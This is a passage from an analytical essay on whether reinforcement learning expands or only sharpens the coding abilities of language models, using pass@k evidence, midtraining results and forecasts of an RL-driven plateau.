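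Mehta and colleagues measured only single attempts, so their results can't show whether training expanded the model's ability or only sharpened it. On Terminal-Bench 4, the model solved none of 66 tasks before training and 5 after, but a model with an average success rate of 4% could also have solved none in 66 runs. Single-attempt scores are common in this area. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for example, tracks pass@1 through more than 100 rounds of RL to a final score of 39.0% on SWE-bench Verified.

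### What a larger test would cost

Sampling hundreds of attempts takes much more computation for agents than for models that write one answer. When Mohsin and colleagues ran eight attempts on each of the 500 SWE-bench Verified issues, the agent took 275,943 steps, or about 69 per attempt. At that rate, giving two models 256 attempts at each of the 270 held-out issues would take about 9.5 million steps. Each attempt also needs its own copy of the repository and a run of its tests.

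A smaller test would spend the extra attempts only on issues that the model learned to solve during training. With eight attempts per issue, the fully trained model solved 38 more issues than the starting model. Giving the starting model 256 fresh attempts at each of 38 newly solved issues would take about 670,000 steps, less than two and a half times as many as the eight-attempt run. If it solved most of them, the improvement was mainly sharpening. Any issues it still failed would be the best candidates for expansion in real software work, and researchers could then read the trained model's repairs to see what the starting model lacked.

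## What each position implies for a plateau in coding progress

If RL only sharpens abilities a model already has, the starting model limits how much RL can improve coding, and developers who reach that limit need a better starting model to make further progress. If RL expands the set of problems a model can solve, that limit doesn't apply, although progress may still slow.

### The ceiling if RL only sharpens

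Suppose RL can raise the success rate only on problems that the starting model already solves within a feasible number of attempts, say 256. The best possible result is a model that solves all of those problems on the first attempt and none of the others, so

pass@1 after RL ≤ pass@256 before RL

A hypothetical model solves 30% of a set of coding problems on one attempt and 70% within 256 attempts. If RL only sharpens, it could raise the model's single-attempt accuracy to at most 70%. Solving the remaining problems would require better pretraining, new data or distillation from a stronger model. Distillation mostly helps developers who are behind, because the leading developer would first have to build a stronger model, such as a larger one that is too expensive to deploy.

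In this example, accuracy could more than double before reaching the ceiling, and real training runs stop well short of it. In Yue and colleagues' 450-step mathematics run, RL closed 57% of the gap between the starting model's single-attempt accuracy and its coverage on training problems, but only 31% on test problems. The same fractions would take the invented model to 53% on training problems and 42% on new ones. A developer who saw the score level off at 42% might conclude that RL had reached its limit, when better sharpening could still add 28 points.

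Even a capped improvement in an agent's accuracy per step can let it finish much longer tasks, because gains per step compound. If a single mistake ruins the task, an agent that gets each step right 90% of the time has an even chance of finishing a task of about 7 steps. If sharpening can raise that rate to 99% but no higher, progress stops once the agent has an even chance of finishing a task of about 69 steps, roughly ten times as long.

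### Slower gains without a ceiling

If RL can find solutions that the starting model would almost never produce, that model's coverage doesn't set a fixed limit on progress. But rare solutions take many attempts to find, on average 1/c if each attempt succeeds with probability c.

In the invented model, 30 of every 100 problems remain unsolved after 256 attempts. Suppose their success rates are spread evenly, on a logarithmic scale, from one in a thousand to one in a billion, which puts five problems in each of the six powers of ten. A developer who samples ten times as many rollouts per problem will solve about five more, and the next five will require another tenfold increase. On a chart of accuracy over time, this could look like a plateau even though every problem can be solved with enough attempts.

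Someone who thinks RL only sharpens existing ability could accept this calculation and say that the developer has only increased the number of attempts. The two positions disagree about whether learning to solve some problems makes solutions to others more likely before training has sampled any of those solutions. If it does, the number of attempts needed to find new solutions needn't keep rising tenfold. On the HAS puzzles, one general method solved the whole family.

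Gains from RL may come suddenly after a long flat stretch, as they did on HAS, and BroRL got a stalled model improving again by sampling more rollouts. A flat training curve is therefore weak evidence that RL has reached a limit.

### Repeated cycles of RL and retraining

Even if each RL run only sharpens the model's existing ability, a series of runs might go further. Developers can collect the programs that pass the tests, train the next starting model on them along with other data, and run RL again.

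For example, suppose RL can learn from solutions that appear at least once in a thousand attempts. The model solves easy problems once in a hundred attempts, medium ones once in 100,000, and hard ones once in ten million, so the first run masters only the easy problems. If training the next model on those solutions makes success on both harder groups a hundred times as likely, the second run can master the medium problems, and after another such improvement a third run can master the hard ones. But if it makes success only twice as likely, the second run will find very few medium solutions, and progress will probably stall. Whether progress continues therefore depends on how much solving easier problems helps with harder ones.

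In a single long RL run, a model already trains on its own successes, but retraining lets developers combine solutions from different models. On LiveCodeBench v5, for example, ProRL v1 and its starting model together solved 160 problems, ten more than the starting model alone. A new model trained on solutions from both could avoid some of the losses RL caused, though training on those solutions would be useful only if it helped with other problems.

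Commenters on LessWrong, an online forum that often discusses AI, doubted that such cycles would work. Their thread, *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning*, is about the paper by Yue and colleagues. One commenter had expected reasoning models to improve through iterated distillation and amplification. Amplification uses extra computation to get better results than the model produces alone. Distillation trains the model to produce those results directly, and the cycle repeats. The commenter argued that RLVR doesn't provide real amplification, and that if the paper's finding held up, it would be "quite bearish for AI timelines".

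Sampling 256 programs and keeping one that passes the tests is a form of amplification, and RL then distils those rare successes into reliable ones. But if the trained model can't solve more problems in 256 attempts than its predecessor could, the next round has nothing new to distil. Coverage fell during the long mathematics run by Yue and colleagues, so repeating the process from the final checkpoint would have started with lower coverage. This objection is sound for a closed loop in which coverage never rises, but it has less force if developers add new problems or data between rounds.

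The same commenter later added that the models in the paper were small and that RL might work differently in models above a certain size. They also thought planning and tool use might hold back progress towards general AI more than reasoning does.

### What an open midtraining recipe shows

Midtraining, a training stage between pretraining and instruction tuning, gives developers another way to improve the starting model. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (Singhal, Jennings and colleagues, 2026) describes the recipe NVIDIA used for two of its Nemotron models. About 40% of the training text comes from changes that programmers submitted to public software projects, along with the surrounding discussion. Another 20% is whole code repositories, and 10% is recorded runs of coding agents.

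They trained a 30-billion-parameter model on 500 billion tokens of this mixture. They then gave it and the original model identical supervised fine-tuning and compared them on four benchmarks. The figures are percentages of tasks solved. "Several attempts" means eight on Terminal-Bench and three on the others.

| Benchmark | Without midtraining, 1 attempt | With midtraining, 1 attempt | Without midtraining, several attempts | With midtraining, several attempts |
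|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 60.7 | 64.5 | 72.2 | 75.0 |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | 55.8 | 62.8 | 72.3 | 77.0 |
| SWE-bench Pro | 32.0 | 35.5 | 41.5 | 45.4 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | 22.6 | 23.6 | 43.8 | 46.1 |

Singhal and colleagues conclude that midtraining enabled the model to solve new problems and made it more reliable. The evidence that it can solve new problems is thin, because three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63%. Part of the gain on SWE-bench Pro also came from better use of the context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once. Without midtraining, 4.1% of attempts failed because the agent filled the window, compared with 0.6% with it. If the attempts saved this way succeeded at the average rate, they would explain about a third of the 3.5-point gain.

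The recipe includes part of the retraining cycle, since some of the recorded runs came from earlier teacher models. In a shorter, 100-billion-token experiment, midtraining raised single-attempt accuracy on SWE-bench Verified by 3.8 points with the recorded runs and by only 0.8 without them. But this wasn't a closed loop, because another developer's model, GLM-5.2, generated most of the fine-tuning data. The experiment shows that earlier models' work can improve a new starting model, but not that a series of models could keep improving by training on its own solutions.

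Singhal and colleagues report pass@k partly because, citing Yue and colleagues, they take it to indicate how much RL can improve a model. If that is right, RL should improve the midtrained model more than the original. They tested this by training both models with 20 steps of GRPO. On SWE-bench Verified, the original model went from 61.2% to 60.4% and the midtrained one from 63.2% to 63.0%. The midtrained model kept its lead, but RL improved neither. They say that a single run this short doesn't show whether midtraining increases how much RL can improve the model.

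Their choice of problems also made such an effect harder to detect. They trained only on problems that each model solved in some attempts but not all. This excluded any problem that the midtrained model could sometimes solve and the original never could, and the ceiling argument predicts that a better starting model helps most on those problems.

Properties of the starting model other than coverage may also matter. Singhal and colleagues, like other researchers, found that very long supervised fine-tuning can reduce what a model later gains from RL, so they limited recorded runs to 10–15% of the mixture. A retraining cycle could have the same problem if each new model trained on a growing number of solutions written by earlier ones.

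### Who has forecast a plateau

Another commenter in the LessWrong thread made the clearest forecast based on pass@k. They argued that training like DeepSeek-R1's might have a ceiling, making it "~pass@400 useful" instead of useful without limit, as RL was for AlphaZero. They reasoned that if base models can't yet solve crucial tasks reliably within about 400 attempts, RL won't make them reliable in a single attempt. The commenter also suspected that the ceiling would be hard to raise quickly by several orders of magnitude, because changing the algorithm and the length of training hadn't helped in the experiments by Yue and colleagues.

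The figure of 400 comes from where the starting and trained models' curves tend to cross, mostly on mathematics problems, so there is no reason to expect the same number for software projects. It also overstates what RL had achieved, because the trained models' single-attempt accuracy was still far below the ceiling.

AlphaZero, which learned chess and Go by playing against itself, is an imperfect comparison. Yue and colleagues note that such systems could keep improving without an obvious limit, but language models choose among vastly more possible outputs and depend on pretraining to find sensible ones. Self-play also supplies an equally strong opponent at every stage, so the system keeps both winning and losing, and the games always provide a training signal. A fixed set of programming problems doesn't get harder as the model improves, so more and more of the problems stop providing one.

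Two better-known forecasts of a slowdown are based on the amount of computation RL uses, not on pass@k. The first is *How far can reasoning models scale* (May 2025), from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. OpenAI had trained o3 with ten times as much computation as o1, apparently counting only the RL stage, and released it four months after o1. Epoch AI argued that at that pace, RL would soon use as much computation as the largest training runs. After that, it could grow only as fast as training computation in general, about fourfold a year.

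The Decoder's *Compute scaling drives reasoning model gains but cannot last forever* put the RL stages of the time at 10^23 to 10^24 arithmetic operations and the largest training runs at over 10^26. If RL compute grew tenfold every three to five months, it would close that gap of 100 to 1,000 times in 6 to 15 months. In the invented model, where each tenfold increase solves another five problems in a hundred, gains would then slow from five points every three to five months to about three points a year.

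Epoch AI also thought developers might run short of suitable problems. But it thought o3 was very unlikely to be at the ceiling, and said better data or algorithms could keep progress fast after growth in computation slowed. It also quoted Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who was more optimistic. He wrote in January 2025 that spending $1 million on the RL stage instead of $0.1 million was enough for "huge gains", and that companies were working to raise spending to hundreds of millions and beyond.

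The other forecast comes from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord. In November 2025, his *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* compared the benefits of more RL and of letting a model reason longer before it answers. On OpenAI's charts for AIME, a mathematics contest, raising accuracy from about 20% to 80% through longer reasoning took 100 times as much computation. Ord estimated that the same improvement would take about 10,000 times as much RL.

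Scaling up RL added little to the total cost of training while RL was a tiny share of it. That changes once RL costs as much as pretraining, as it apparently did for xAI's Grok 4. From that point, a tenfold increase in RL multiplies the total training cost by 5.5, from 2 units to 11. Ord expected scaling RL by 10 or 100 times to bring perhaps one or two more jumps in reasoning ability, after which the cheap gains would end. Further progress would then depend mainly on longer reasoning, which users pay for every time they run the model.

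Ord's argument doesn't depend on RL only sharpening a model's ability, and he writes that RL has a record of finding solutions that go beyond a system's training data. The weakness of his forecast is that it extends trends from one company's methods, mostly on one mathematics contest. A more efficient algorithm could change the relationship between computation and accuracy, although none of the six that Yue and colleagues tried came close to the ceiling.

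### Why rising benchmark scores don't settle the question

Coding scores have continued to rise. In *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* (July 2026), OpenAI reported that scores on the public part of SWE-bench Pro, a benchmark of longer software tasks, had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. It also estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken. If so, a model that scores 80.3% must have passed at least a third of the broken tasks, even if it solved all the others. Scores this high are therefore hard to interpret.

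A rise this large is evidence against any forecast of an early plateau in coding as a whole, but it doesn't show that RL expands coverage. Scores can also pass one model's ceiling when developers replace the model. Suppose RL takes the invented model from 30% to 50%, below its ceiling of 70%. A year later, the developer releases a model that starts at 45% with a ceiling of 90%, and RL takes it to 75%. The published scores rise from 50% to 75%, past the first model's ceiling, although RL only sharpened each model.

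Ord's rule of thumb also suggests that RL computation alone didn't produce the rise on SWE-bench Pro. If gaining 60 points takes 10,000 times as much computation, gaining 57 takes about 6,000 times as much. Even if RL computation grew tenfold every three months, it would grow less than 500-fold in eight months. Either the rule doesn't apply to coding, or much of the improvement came from other sources, such as better starting models, better training methods and longer reasoning.

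The software around the model can also change its score a lot. Singhal and colleagues ran one model, without midtraining, in six agent programs, and its scores on SWE-bench Verified ranged from 42.1% to 59.7%. Two published scores may therefore differ by many points even if the models are equally good.

Comparisons that allow many attempts have the same problem when the models were trained from different base models. OpenAI's o3 did better in competition programming with 50 submissions than a version of o1 had done with 10,000. That would be strong evidence of expansion if both had started from the same base model, but o3 may have started from a better one. Laboratories rarely publish pass@k for their models before and after RL, so outsiders can't tell whether the gain came from RL or from a better base model.

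### Observations that would distinguish the positions

A general slowdown is compatible with both positions, so it would not distinguish them. The observations in the table would distinguish them better, assuming that researchers choose the number of attempts beforehand and add no outside solutions unless stated.

| Observation | If RL only sharpens | If RL expands coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Single-attempt accuracy on new problems after a very long run | Stays below the starting model's coverage | Can rise above it |
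| Problems the starting model failed in thousands of attempts | The trained model solves no more than a repeat test of the starting model would | The trained model solves clearly more, and reliably |
| Several cycles of RL and retraining on the models' own solutions | Coverage soon stops rising | Coverage keeps rising, perhaps more slowly each time |
| RL from two starting models with equal pass@1 but different coverage | The one with greater coverage reaches a higher final score | The one with less coverage can catch up |
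| Much more RL from the same starting model | Gains stop at or below the ceiling | Gains can continue, sometimes after a long flat stretch |

The result on repeated cycles would matter most for long-term forecasts. If coverage kept rising over several cycles without a stronger teacher or new human data, the ceiling on a single run would barely affect how far the series could go. If coverage stopped rising, developers would need to keep finding improvements elsewhere, as NVIDIA did with midtraining.

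Comparing two starting models would be easier, because Singhal and colleagues already have a pair that differ only in midtraining. They would first need to measure coverage over hundreds of attempts instead of three, and then do a much longer RL run that includes problems only one of the models can sometimes solve.
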